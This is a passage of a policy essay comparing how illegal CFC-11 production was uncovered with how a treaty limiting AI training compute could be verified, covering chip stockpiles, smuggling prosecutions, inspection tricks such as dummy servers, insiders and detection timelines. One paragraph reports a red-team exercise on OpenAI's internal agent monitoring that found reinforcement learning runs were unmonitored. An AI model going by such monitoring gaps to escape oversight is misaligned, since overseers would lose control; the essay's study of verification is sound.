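In some ways old chips are easier to account for than old foam. They don't evaporate, they can be counted one by one, and a manufacturer can give each one a serial number. A hidden stock also stops growing once new production is under control, so Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when an agreement begins. But they also expect this search to be the first part of the system to fail as limits get stricter. Scott Alexander is more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, says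 that finding the existing chips is "only slightly harder" than controlling new ones, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records can lead inspectors to the others. They disagree partly because Alexander is concerned with the great majority of chips, whereas a strict limit depends on the last fraction of a percent.

### Twenty million chips

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners not named in the data, and the other 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

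Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of this remainder, which would leave "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It would rule out a secret project with ten million chips, for example.

On the scaling used earlier, even a million H100s would exceed the strictest limit in the treaty proposals, 10^24 FLOP, in about 16 minutes, and the loosest, 10^27 FLOP, in 11 days. To rule out a year-long run at the loosest limit, inspectors could leave no more than about 31,000 of the 20.2 million chips, or one in 650, unaccounted for. At the strictest limit, that number falls to about 31.

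The figure of a million also depends on a judgement about how many owners investigators could identify, and on the assumption that those owners are hiding nothing. A company with 500,000 chips could move 5,000 of them to an unlisted building without changing the ownership count. If owners did this with 1% of the 15.7 million traced chips, 157,000 would be hidden. Tracing a chip's owner does not necessarily reveal its location, and Epoch AI's latest map of sites misses about half of world capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics cards. Newer chips do more work than an H100, so a million chips may amount to much more than a million H100-equivalents.

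Smuggling makes the ownership figures even less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. Court cases and press investigations had produced evidence of nearly 300,000, and the rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling. Smuggling has continued, and Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traces routes through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

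These chips may overlap with the 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not trace, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice. The range of the smuggling estimate alone is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, so an opening balance for China drawn up today would have an error of about that size.

Comparing two independent counts might reveal uncounted chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to add up every chip that China has obtained by any means, and a companion article estimates how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models. If known models needed far more compute than the known chips could supply, there would have to be other chips. Researchers made the same kind of comparison for CFC-11, between industry inventories and air measurements. The weakness for AI is that the estimate of demand would leave out secret models, so chips used only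 for those models would be missing from both counts.

### How much a well-prepared state could hide

The most specific estimate of how many AI chips a state could divert comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen and colleagues for the AI Futures Project. The Project is a forecasting group whose staff want the United States and China to control AI jointly. In the scenario, the two countries do so and delay superintelligence until 2040. They put almost all AI chips in data centres that both sides can audit. *AI 2040* assumes that China will cheat if it can, so the plan has to work even with some chips missing.

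The group's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the time the deal starts "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". A list of ideas for further research below the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The scenario has about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, so the range would be roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million.

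The range assumes that the United States and China both carry out the plan competently and that China has one year to prepare. A government that saw an agreement coming earlier could start earlier. The estimate covers the stock at the start of the deal and does not account for the chance that the United States later finds the hidden project. It also depends heavily on the standard of evidence. American agencies might strongly suspect a diversion well below 1.4% without being able to prove it, and would then have to decide whether to sign.

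Alexander says inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden, close to the top of the group's range. Alexander contributed some of the scenario's text, so this agreement is not independent support.

Larsen and colleagues acknowledge the estimate's weakness, writing that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty". They think more work could improve the analysis considerably.

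The smuggling record gives some reason to think 1.4% is too low. If each of the 20.2 million chips in the ownership count is treated as one H100, Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world total, and the part supported by public evidence is about 1.4%. The comparison is crude. Smugglers had several years, and American enforcement was probably weaker than the scenario assumes. But a Chinese government diverting chips could take them from companies that had bought them legally or from its own factories, instead of smuggling them.

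Even the bottom of the range is too high for an agreement with a fixed limit on training runs. A project with 200,000 H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in eight weeks, and one with 1.5 million could do it in just over a week. The AI Futures Project's plan can tolerate such a project because it relies on the lawful developers staying far ahead. The group estimates that cutting research compute to a tenth makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about six times slower (80% interval: 3.5 to 8). According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

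Critics doubt that a shortage of chips would hold a secret project back for so long. One reader calculated that 1.5 million H100-equivalents perform at least 1.5 million times as many operations per second as a human brain, assuming a brain performs about 10^15. Larsen's group replied that secret projects can pick up new algorithms from others but cannot easily pick up more compute, which is why its plan allows lawful compute to grow and restricts algorithm research. The reader then asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the restricted algorithms. The plan does not fully solve this problem, although a project with little compute could run fewer of the experiments it would need.

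In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, another critic argued that if researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, and both governments knew of it, each could run such systems on a small hidden stock of chips. Counting chips would then be of little use unless the count was almost perfect.

Tom Davidson objects to the growth in lawful compute because, if the agreement collapsed, the parties could quickly turn the additional chips to the research it had forbidden. Larsen's group takes the objection seriously and suggests a version of the plan that limits compute instead of algorithms, which it says would be easier to enforce. But a tighter limit on lawful compute would also make any hidden stock matter more. In a world with 200 million H100-equivalents, a secret project with 1.5 million has less than 1% of the total. If the parties dismantled nine-tenths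 of the lawful chips after signing, the same project would have about 7%.

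## What investigators and insiders can find

If a count shows that chips are missing, someone still has to find out who took them and why. The air measurements left similar questions about CFC-11. In the summer of 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency answered several of them by asking Chinese foam makers what they put in their foam.

### Asking the foam makers

The Environmental Investigation Agency had a good idea of where to look. CFC-11 is a blowing agent, which makes the bubbles in foam, and China has the world's largest market for polyurethane foam. According to UPI (2018), the agency's researchers searched the internet and found 25 factories that made foam or sold its main ingredients. They spoke to owners or operators at 21, and 18 freely admitted using CFC-11. These people thought they were talking to buyers, according to a summary of the agency's *Blowing It* (2018).

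The 18 companies were spread across ten provinces, and some were very frank. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018) reports that one factory kept a stock of HCFC-141b, the legal alternative, "just for show" when inspectors came. Dacheng Shengshi Tianchuang Chemical had a sign outside identifying it as a farming plant. At Dacheng Desheng Chemical, an employee showed the visitors barrels of CFC-11. A representative of Dacheng Aoyang Chemical said the company got its blends through customs by boxing the barrels in boards and smearing them with putty so that nobody would want to open them. Several companies said they knew CFC-11 was illegal and used it because it was typically about $150 a tonne cheaper and made better foam.

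The companies were more guarded about their suppliers. One described producers who moved often to avoid inspectors, and Dacheng Aoyang mentioned unlicensed factories in Inner Mongolia, but the companies were reluctant to give exact locations. The agency therefore learned much more about the gas's users than its producers.

The figure of 18 out of 21 may not represent the industry, because the companies were not a random sample of the roughly 3,500 small and medium-sized firms in China's rigid foam industry. Firms that advertise online may differ from those that don't, and a salesman who thinks a customer wants cheap foam has a reason to say that everyone uses CFC-11. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 64% to 97%. The sellers' own guesses also varied. One trader put CFC-11 at 70% of the blowing agent used in China. Dacheng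 Aoyang's representative thought the market used ten times as much CFC-11 as HCFC-141b, which would put CFC-11's share at about 91% if there were no other blowing agents.

Laboratory tests made the Environmental Investigation Agency less dependent on what sellers said. Yang writes that the agency bought chemical samples online and tested them. In November 2018, its report *Tip of the Iceberg* added independent tests that confirmed CFC-11 in foam from companies it had investigated earlier. The companies had provided the samples themselves. A positive test is good evidence that a particular company used CFC-11, but a few such tests can't show how common the practice was.

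### What reporters found in Shandong

Reporters reached a similar conclusion in June 2018, based partly on the agency's early findings and partly on their own. The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* describes Xingfu, a town in Shandong where about 1,700 businesses help make cooking and refrigeration equipment. Zhang Wenbo, who owned a refrigerator factory there, said he and others had chosen the cheaper foam agent to survive, and nobody had come to check what they used. During the interview, four officials walked in, gave Zhang a leaflet warning against CFC-11, among other things, and ordered the factory to close.

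The reporters also found official documents that mentioned illegal production long before NOAA's team published its measurements. In 2015, officials said that Shandong had shut down 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical since 2013. A provincial environment office described "quite vigorous illegal production" in 2016, and an environment official, Shao Changying, reported in 2017 that foam makers were still using a lot of CFC-11. According to a court verdict, one plant made 1,100 tons of CFC-11 in 11 months before the authorities shut it in 2012, and its waste killed fish at nearby farms.

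So some officials in Shandong knew about the problem for years while China was reporting almost no production. This makes it implausible that every level of government was unaware, though it does not prove that the ministry in Beijing knew. In Scientific American's *Mystery Solved*, Avipsa Mahapatra of the Environmental Investigation Agency recalled people at some businesses boasting that municipal offices phoned to warn them before an inspection.

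The reporters and the agency also found a motive that fits the timing. According to Yang, China tightened its fire-safety and energy-efficiency standards for buildings in 2012 and began phasing out HCFC-141b, the legal blowing agent for insulation foam, in 2013. Builders needed more insulation just as HCFC-141b became scarcer and more expensive. CFC-11 emissions began to rise in the same year.

David Sherry, a British expert on ozone chemicals, doubted that foam makers could account for so much gas. He told The New York Times that it was a very large amount to appear so suddenly. The output of the plant that was shut down in 2012 suggests that it was at least possible. Eleven plants producing at the same rate would make about 13,000 tons a year, which equals the unexplained rise in emissions. Actual production must have been higher than emissions, because foam traps much of the gas.

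### How the two kinds of evidence fitted together

The Environmental Investigation Agency used what the companies had told it to estimate China's emissions. According to Yang, its estimate for 2012 to 2017 was between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes a year. That range lies within the 8,000 to 18,000 tonnes that NOAA's team estimated for the global increase. It is 79% to 94% of the team's central estimate, which is why the agency could say that foam explained most of the new emissions.

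This agreement is encouraging but not very strong confirmation. The scientists' range was wide, and the agency knew the figure it was trying to explain before it began. If the companies exaggerated how common CFC-11 was, the estimate is too high. Scientists later measured a smaller rise in eastern China, about 7,000 tonnes a year, though their stations covered only part of the country.

| | Air measurements | Fieldwork |
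|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Global rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year | 10,307–12,165 tonnes a year in China, extrapolated from interviews |
| Place | Eastern Asia, later narrowed to eastern China | Named companies in ten provinces |
| Use | Unknown | Insulating foam |
| Motive | Unknown | Lower price, better foam, scarce legal substitute |
| Main weakness | Few stations near possible sources | Reliance on what sellers said |

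The two kinds of evidence had different weaknesses, so each could support the other. A seller might lie about using CFC-11, but the lie could not change the air samples collected in Hawaii. A scientist who suspected that old foam was leaking faster would have to explain why so many companies said they were using new gas.

### China's objection

At the treaty meeting in July 2018, the Chinese delegation praised the scientists' paper but rejected the agency's report. It said the agency had relied on uncorroborated data from unreliable sources on social media and had collected evidence illegally.

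The complaint about corroboration was partly fair, because much of the report rested on private conversations. The complaint about methods is less relevant to whether the findings were true, because posing as a customer may break a local law but doesn't affect which chemicals the foam contains.

Chinese inspectors then visited the companies on the Environmental Investigation Agency's list. The agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production* quotes a Chinese embassy letter giving the results for 19 firms. Inspectors had found CFC-11 at one firm and no CFCs at 12, and were still investigating the other six. The authorities had also discovered two businesses making CFC-11 and CFC-12, and the police had filed charges.

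One positive result out of 13 is far below 18 admissions out of 21. Some sellers may have boasted about a product they did not have, but companies also had time to get rid of any CFC-11 before the inspections. Yang records that the agency gave the authorities ten names on 19 and 22 June and nine more on 6 July, and the press covered the story during the same weeks. If all 13 companies had been using CFC-11 and nine in ten had removed it in time, inspectors would expect to find it at one or two of them, which is about what happened. The inspections confirmed that some foam makers used the gas, but they were a poor test of how many had used it in May.

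Yang concludes that the agency's reporting showed the value of third-party oversight "despite some inaccuracies". This seems right. The agency's estimates of scale were rough, but it correctly identified which industry was cheating and why, neither of which appeared in China's reports to the Ozone Secretariat.

### Why it would be harder with AI

The agency's method worked because foam makers needed customers. They advertised, answered questions from strangers and sold a product that anyone could take to a laboratory. A secret government AI project might do none of this, while a company that broke a limit would probably do some of it.

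A government project has no customers for an investigator to impersonate, but it does need chips, transformers, cooling equipment and people who can repair them. Investigators might learn more from its suppliers than from the project itself, perhaps by posing as a chip broker. A government could hinder them by ordering through ordinary companies or taking chips from firms that already own them.

Talking is also riskier for staff on a secret state project, who could go to prison for speaking to a foreigner, than it was for foam makers, who had little to fear because, as Shao wrote, few offenders had received the punishment they deserved. The chance of a leak then depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the project in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 10% with 100 people and about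 63% with 1,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and people in a closely watched project may be far less likely to talk. A project that gave more of its work to AI systems would also need fewer people.

A company has a harder time keeping its staff quiet. Engineers change jobs, talk to friends at other firms and can often speak to a journalist without risking prison. But most may know only their own part of a project. Someone improving a model's training data may not know how many chips the training run used or whether the company declared them.

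The product is also a weaker clue for AI. If a company sells access to a model, outsiders can test what it can do, but they can't work out from those tests how much compute went into it. Better algorithms might have produced the same abilities with less compute, and the company could have trained it partly on another model's answers. If the company keeps the model for its own use, outsiders have nothing to test.

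Even with a stolen copy of the model, investigators might not be able to tell whether its training exceeded the limit. Training compute depends on the number of parameters, which they could count in the file, and the amount of training text, which the file need not record. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed limit, after about 2.4 trillion pieces of text. A model of that size could come from a lawful run that stopped at two trillion or an unlawful one that continued to ten trillion. Investigators would need logs or testimony to tell the two apart.

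### What the chip-smuggling cases show

The illegal trade in AI chips is more like the CFC-11 trade because smugglers also need suppliers, middlemen and buyers. Prosecutors have traced many of the deals.

In March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed charges against three people over servers sent to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says they conspired to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers, using false documents and a company that hid the real customers. One of them, Wally Liaw, co-founded the server maker Super Micro and has pleaded not guilty. Another, the broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in November to four counts and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

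The allegations about inspections matter most for an AI agreement. In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the inspectors saw non-working dummies because the real servers had already gone to China. If each real server held eight chips, as is common, there would be nearly 17,000 chips in total. Even if they were no faster than H100s, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a week. One auditor was away during the count, staying in lodgings with a buyer. In December 2025, according to the indictment, a recording captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the night before a visit by the US Department of Commerce. At the inspection, Sun allegedly pretended to be a law firm's assistant.

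The foam factory with a stock of legal HCFC-141b had used much the same trick. Treaty inspectors who only counted machines and read their labels could be fooled the same way. To avoid this, they could choose servers at random, switch them on and have them do a calculation that a dummy could not do. They would also need to arrive with little warning.

Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China, 50 through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly. Another 56 never left Taiwan. The rules required staff to visit any customer buying more than eight such servers, but prosecutors say the Nvidia manager authorised the release of the chips and that some defendants set up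 fake websites. Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrests of its former employees.

In October, the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company. He faces charges for allegedly sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through other countries with false paperwork, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). An FBI official said the buyer was the Chinese government. In cases against other defendants, EconoTimes describes a supposed property company in Tampa that bought chips but had never completed a property deal, and a Houston warehouse where Nvidia's labels were replaced with those of a nonexistent brand.

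*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) counts eleven people charged in four American cases between November 2025 and October 2026. The four cases do not include the larger Super Micro case. At an assumed $35,000 each, $974 million would buy about 28,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China.

The chip investigations found names and routes, as the Environmental Investigation Agency did, but the agency also learned what the gas was for. The chip cases mostly end at the Chinese border or with a Chinese buyer, so they show that someone acquired the hardware illegally but not what it was used to compute. They also depended on access to people and records outside China. Prosecutors could arrest a broker in California and offer a deal in return for testimony, but they could not do the same to the manager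 of a government data centre in China. If a government diverted chips made in its own factories, there might be no foreign broker to arrest.

### Protecting and placing people inside

Staff at a data centre can see things that a broker cannot. China recognised the value of insiders after the CFC-11 case, setting up a hotline and offering rewards for reporting illegal producers, according to Yang.

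Several laws now protect people who report dangers at AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but only if their job includes assessing or managing serious safety risks. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An electrician who noticed an unlisted hall full of chips would not be covered and would have to rely on more general employment law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, proposed to protect contractors as well and to stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

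None of these laws was written for a treaty. If governments agreed on a compute limit, they would have to make it legal for employees to report a breach of the limit or a hidden site to the treaty's inspectors as well as to their own government. Otherwise, an employee who discovered a violation by the state might be able to report it only to that state.

Rewards could help too. The parties could easily afford a reward of a few million dollars, which is more than Rahman estimates the hardware for the smallest forbidden run would cost. The reward would be less tempting to someone who could not leave the country or whose family would stay behind, which is one reason to share Rahman's low opinion of whistleblowing as a check on states.

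Companies can also bring in outsiders before anything has gone wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot block the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

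In an earlier exercise, two researchers with this kind of access, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. A customer could not have discovered this by testing OpenAI's products.

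The researchers, however, were studying the behaviour of AI agents, not checking how much compute the company used. To enforce a compute limit, resident evaluators would need to see the full list of sites and jobs, and to speak to staff without a manager present. They would also need a right to stay, since a company that lets them in voluntarily can ask them to leave. Even then, they might miss a project that only a few senior people knew about. A government would also be much less willing to have foreign examiners inside a military laboratory than Anthropic was to let the researchers in.

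### Whether investigators need a signal first

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency had its first ten names ready about a month after NOAA's team published its measurements, which suggests that the evidence had been fairly easy to find for anyone looking. Shandong's own reports and the court verdict had existed for years, but a plant that poisoned some fish farms would have seemed a local crime to an outsider. Once scientists had shown that thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 were coming from somewhere in eastern Asia, the same case looked like part of a global breach.

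The chip cases show that investigators can manage without a global measurement when they have records to check. A buyer whose business makes no sense, or a shipment whose destination keeps changing, may be enough to begin an inquiry. An AI agreement could provide more such leads by requiring states to register chips and declare sites. If a balance showed 20,000 chips missing after a sale to one distributor, investigators would know to talk to that distributor's employees. They would have no such lead to a hidden project that used chips left out of the first declaration, and finding it might depend on an insider coming forward.

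The measurements also made the accusation harder to dismiss. China could call the agency's witnesses unreliable, but it accepted that the scientists had found a real problem. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Exposé of illegal CFC-11 in China tops Montreal Protocol agenda in Vienna* (2018) reports that in July China was still not convinced that its foam makers could account for the whole problem. If a single defector said that a government was training a forbidden model underground, the government could deny it, and other states might have no independent evidence either way.

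An agreement could deal with this by letting inspectors visit a site based on credible testimony alone. States would worry that rivals might invent witnesses to get inside military bases, so they would probably want a neutral panel to question the witness first. The panel would have to work quickly, because the project's managers might learn that someone had talked and move the chips.

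## How long detection took, and how long an AI breach would need

Inspectors may find an empty building if they act slowly on a tip, and if they take years to find a site, the forbidden model may already be finished. The CFC-11 investigation was very slow by that standard. Emissions began to rise in 2013, NOAA's team published its finding in May 2018, and researchers didn't trace much of the rise to eastern China until May 2019. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because the signal was small and the atmosphere varies naturally, but some of it came from slow procedures and from nobody looking at existing data.

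### Where the time went

| Period | What happened | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | Emissions rise and Montzka notices odd readings | A small signal, diluted worldwide |
| 2014–2016 | The slowdown becomes clear on three measurement systems | Natural variation as large as the breach |
| 2016–November 2017 | NOAA's team tests other explanations | Imperfect models and trust in past compliance |
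| November 2017–May 2018 | *Nature* reviews and publishes the paper | Procedure |
| May 2018–May 2019 | Researchers trace much of the rise to eastern China | Late use of regional data and thin coverage |

Montzka noticed the change fairly early. He told Scientific American that samples from 2014 showed suspicious "bumps and wiggles", which made him wonder if he had made a laboratory mistake. He checked all three ways of measuring the gas and then went to AGAGE, the other global network. The slowdown had begun to appear in AGAGE's data too, but Ray Weiss, one of the network's leaders, said that Montzka had looked more closely. Both networks were recording the effects of the violation, but it still took one curious scientist to start the investigation.

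Montzka could not have proved much in 2014. Changes in the winds can bias the emissions estimate for a single year by as much as 10 Gg, and the violation added only about 13 Gg a year. If these errors are independent from year to year, averaging over several years divides them by the square root of the number of years. A rise of 13 Gg then exceeds twice the error after (2 × 10 ÷ 13)², or about 2.4 years. A rise half as large would take four times as long, nearly ten years. This calculation is rough, because the wind errors partly cancel and emissions did not jump all at once, but it suggests that a global network needed two or three years of data to detect this breach and that a smaller one might have gone undetected for a decade.

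By 2016, the team had those years of data. *On the Uneven Decline of Atmospheric CFC-11*, an abstract by Montzka, Dutton and colleagues for a NOAA meeting, reported that the yearly fall in atmospheric CFC-11 levels had slowed from 2.2 to 1.3 ppt. In slides with the same title, they calculated that emissions had risen by 30%, or about 18 Gg a year. They found this "very difficult to understand" given how well countries had complied in the past.

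They had a good scientific reason for caution, because their model suggested that the amount of CFC-11 returning from the stratosphere had varied naturally by between −8 and +16 Gg a year, enough to look like the breach. Less convincingly, they called higher emissions "improbable" in their abstract because global production had been essentially zero since 2007. That figure came from the parties' own reports, which would have looked the same if a country had been cheating.

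The team was still undecided a year later. *On the unsteady decline of atmospheric CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2017) asked whether emissions were really increasing or the stratosphere had changed in ways that models did not capture. Another abstract from that year, *The Continued Slowdown in the Decline of Atmospheric CFC-11*, said the cause "remains unclear" and described the three-dimensional simulations the team was using to find out. Specialists could have heard about the anomaly two years before the *Nature* paper, but nobody had yet accused anyone of breaking the treaty.

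Better models might have shortened this stage. The 2018 paper said that the winds could explain up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. *The surprising case of CFC-11* (Montzka 2020), slides for a talk in Toronto, said that some of the original simulations had overestimated this effect and that later ones put it below 10%. With those results in 2016, the team could probably have ruled out an innocent explanation sooner.

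*Nature* received the paper on 7 November 2017, accepted it 19 weeks later and published it online on 16 May 2018. Six months is normal for a scientific journal, and the review gave other governments a reason to trust the result. But the delay was procedural, and a treaty body with its own reviewers could have made it much shorter.

The year spent locating the source is harder to defend. Pollution spikes at Gosan in South Korea had been growing since 2013, according to Chipperfield and colleagues. The scientists who later traced the emissions began looking at other stations after the 2018 paper, according to their account in Dialogue Earth, *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*. If someone had compared each year's spikes with the previous year's, the rise might have been obvious by 2015. The two or three years of waiting were physically unavoidable only at the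 remote stations.

Geography also helped. The researchers write in Dialogue Earth that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south. Even the 2019 answer was incomplete. A follow-up NOAA study, which included air samples from two aircraft campaigns, found that emissions had also risen significantly in temperate western Asia and tropical Asia. The Conversation (2019) argued that expanding the regional networks would let scientists identify future breaches more quickly.

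Another anomaly had gone unexplained for longer. From 2002, the decline in CFC-11 should have sped up each year as the bank emptied, but it did not. The treaty's scientists published new projections in 2003, 2007, 2011 and 2014. Each started from the latest measurements, so the gap between projected and measured levels had to open again, which may have made the problem look smaller than it was. Montzka estimated that emissions were 25 to 30 Gg a year above what the shrinking bank should have released, about twice the rise that the 2018 paper reported. Some of this excess may have come from illegal production before 2013, or the experts may have misjudged the bank. Either way, people were used to a mismatch by the time the real warning came.

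### What the delay cost

Chipperfield and colleagues estimated the extra CFC-11 at 120 to 440 Gg. The lower figure comes from comparing measured emissions with the 2002–2012 trend, and the higher from comparing them with the release experts expected from the bank. The researchers expect the extra gas to delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica.

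These figures cover the whole violation, including the years when nobody could have detected it. The effect of late detection alone can be estimated from the panel's finding that every 1,000 Gg of emissions postpones global recovery by about three years. The extra emissions averaged between 15 and 55 Gg a year over eight years, so each year of the violation delayed recovery by between about two weeks and two months. If the parties had stopped the violation two years earlier, recovery would have come between one and four months sooner.

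Some of the damage is still to come, because foam makers sealed much of the illegal gas into insulation. The panel expects the violation to add 60 to 200 Gg of emissions between 2020 and 2060. The timing of detection still mattered a great deal. An earlier assessment found that if emissions had stayed near 67 Gg a year, ozone-depleting chlorine would have returned to its 1980 level about 7 years late over the middle latitudes and 20 years late over the poles.

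Montzka describes the case as an "early detection", which is reasonable for a gas that does its harm over decades. The harm grew roughly in proportion to the delay, so one more year made the outcome slightly worse. With AI, the harm may not increase gradually, because most of it could follow from the completion of a single training run.

### How long a forbidden run would take

The time a violator needs depends on the limit, the number of chips and how efficiently they work. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If 40% of their rated speed goes into training, then:

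training time = training limit ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × 10^15 × 0.4)

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents performs 4 × 10^18 useful FLOP a second, so it reaches 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The table lists the times for other limits and sites.

| Training limit | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
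| 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

These times are about 2.5 times as long as those given by the simpler method of scaling Scher and colleagues' estimate for 16 chips. That estimate implies that each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second.

From the start of 2013 to the publication of NOAA's paper, such a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could have performed almost 7 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough for nearly 70 runs of 10^25 FLOP, or nearly 700 of 10^24, but not for one of 10^27. The six months *Nature* took to handle the paper would have been enough for six runs of 10^25 FLOP. A detection system as slow as the one for CFC-11 could therefore catch a site of this size before it finished a run at the loosest of the proposed limits, but not at any of the others.

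Inspectors also need time to act. Suppose they need 30 days to confirm a report, reach the site and have the chips switched off. With 10,000 H100-equivalents and a limit of 10^26, they could discover the run as late as eight months after it began and still stop it. With a limit of 10^25, the run would be over before they could stop it, even if they learned of it on the first day. At the lower limits, inspectors have to find the site or the missing chips before training begins. They would therefore need to look for construction, purchases and deliveries, because the run's electricity use and heat would appear too late.

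Ten thousand H100-equivalents is a small number for a determined state. Epoch AI's range for the number smuggled into China starts at 290,000, and even that many, at 40% utilisation, would perform 10^27 FLOP in about 100 days.

Better algorithms shorten these times. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents wants to train a model that takes 10^27 FLOP with today's algorithms, which would take its chips eight years. If the violator waits two years, the same ability takes a ninth as much compute, so the run lasts less than 11 months and the model is finished less than three years from now.

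That later run would use only about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so it would be lawful under a limit fixed at 10^27. To keep forbidding the same ability, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year, and the time inspectors have to detect a breach would shrink at the same rate. A detection system that was fast enough when the parties signed could be too slow a few years later, even if it worked as well as before.

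AI systems could improve considerably before a breach is detected. METR measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. METR (2026) reports that this length doubled about every 7 months in its original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it grows a little over threefold in a year. METR cautions that the trend depends somewhat on its choice of tasks.

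Applying this rate to a hidden project would be a mistake, because the systems that METR tests come mostly from companies with large staffs and enormous amounts of compute. An agreement might slow even those companies. But a hidden project could still benefit from lawful progress by copying published methods or using lawful AI models in its research, so a year's delay in finding it would matter more when the rest of the field is moving quickly.

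### Whether a hidden project would be slow

The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would usually have much longer than these training times suggest. It argues that compute drives progress, because researchers need it to test new ideas as well as to train the final model. In one branch of its *AI 2040* scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 as much compute as lawful researchers.

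The group estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow progress sixfold. If the same relationship held for a 200-fold cut, which is a long extrapolation, progress would be about 60 times slower. A month of progress at full compute would then take the hidden project five years, about as long as it took to expose the CFC-11 makers. The group's 80% interval for the tenfold cut is a slowdown of 3.5 to 8 times, which extrapolates to 18 to 120 times for the 200-fold cut. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the group's plan, likewise say that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones.

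A slow project also has more chances to be caught. Suppose that intelligence agencies, defectors and inspectors together have a 20% chance of discovering it each year. They would have an 89% chance of finding a project that lasted ten years, but only a 2% chance of finding one that lasted a month. The 20% is invented, but some people debating the plan online are more optimistic about espionage. One gave it a better than 70% chance of eventually exposing a covert project, assuming the great powers had already shut down chip production.

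Hidden chips would also wear out. The same commenter thought that most would fail after about five years of use. If so, 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform only about 6 × 10^26 FLOP before they failed, so a violator who could not replace them would never finish a run of 10^27 FLOP. Finishing within five years would require at least 16,000 chips.

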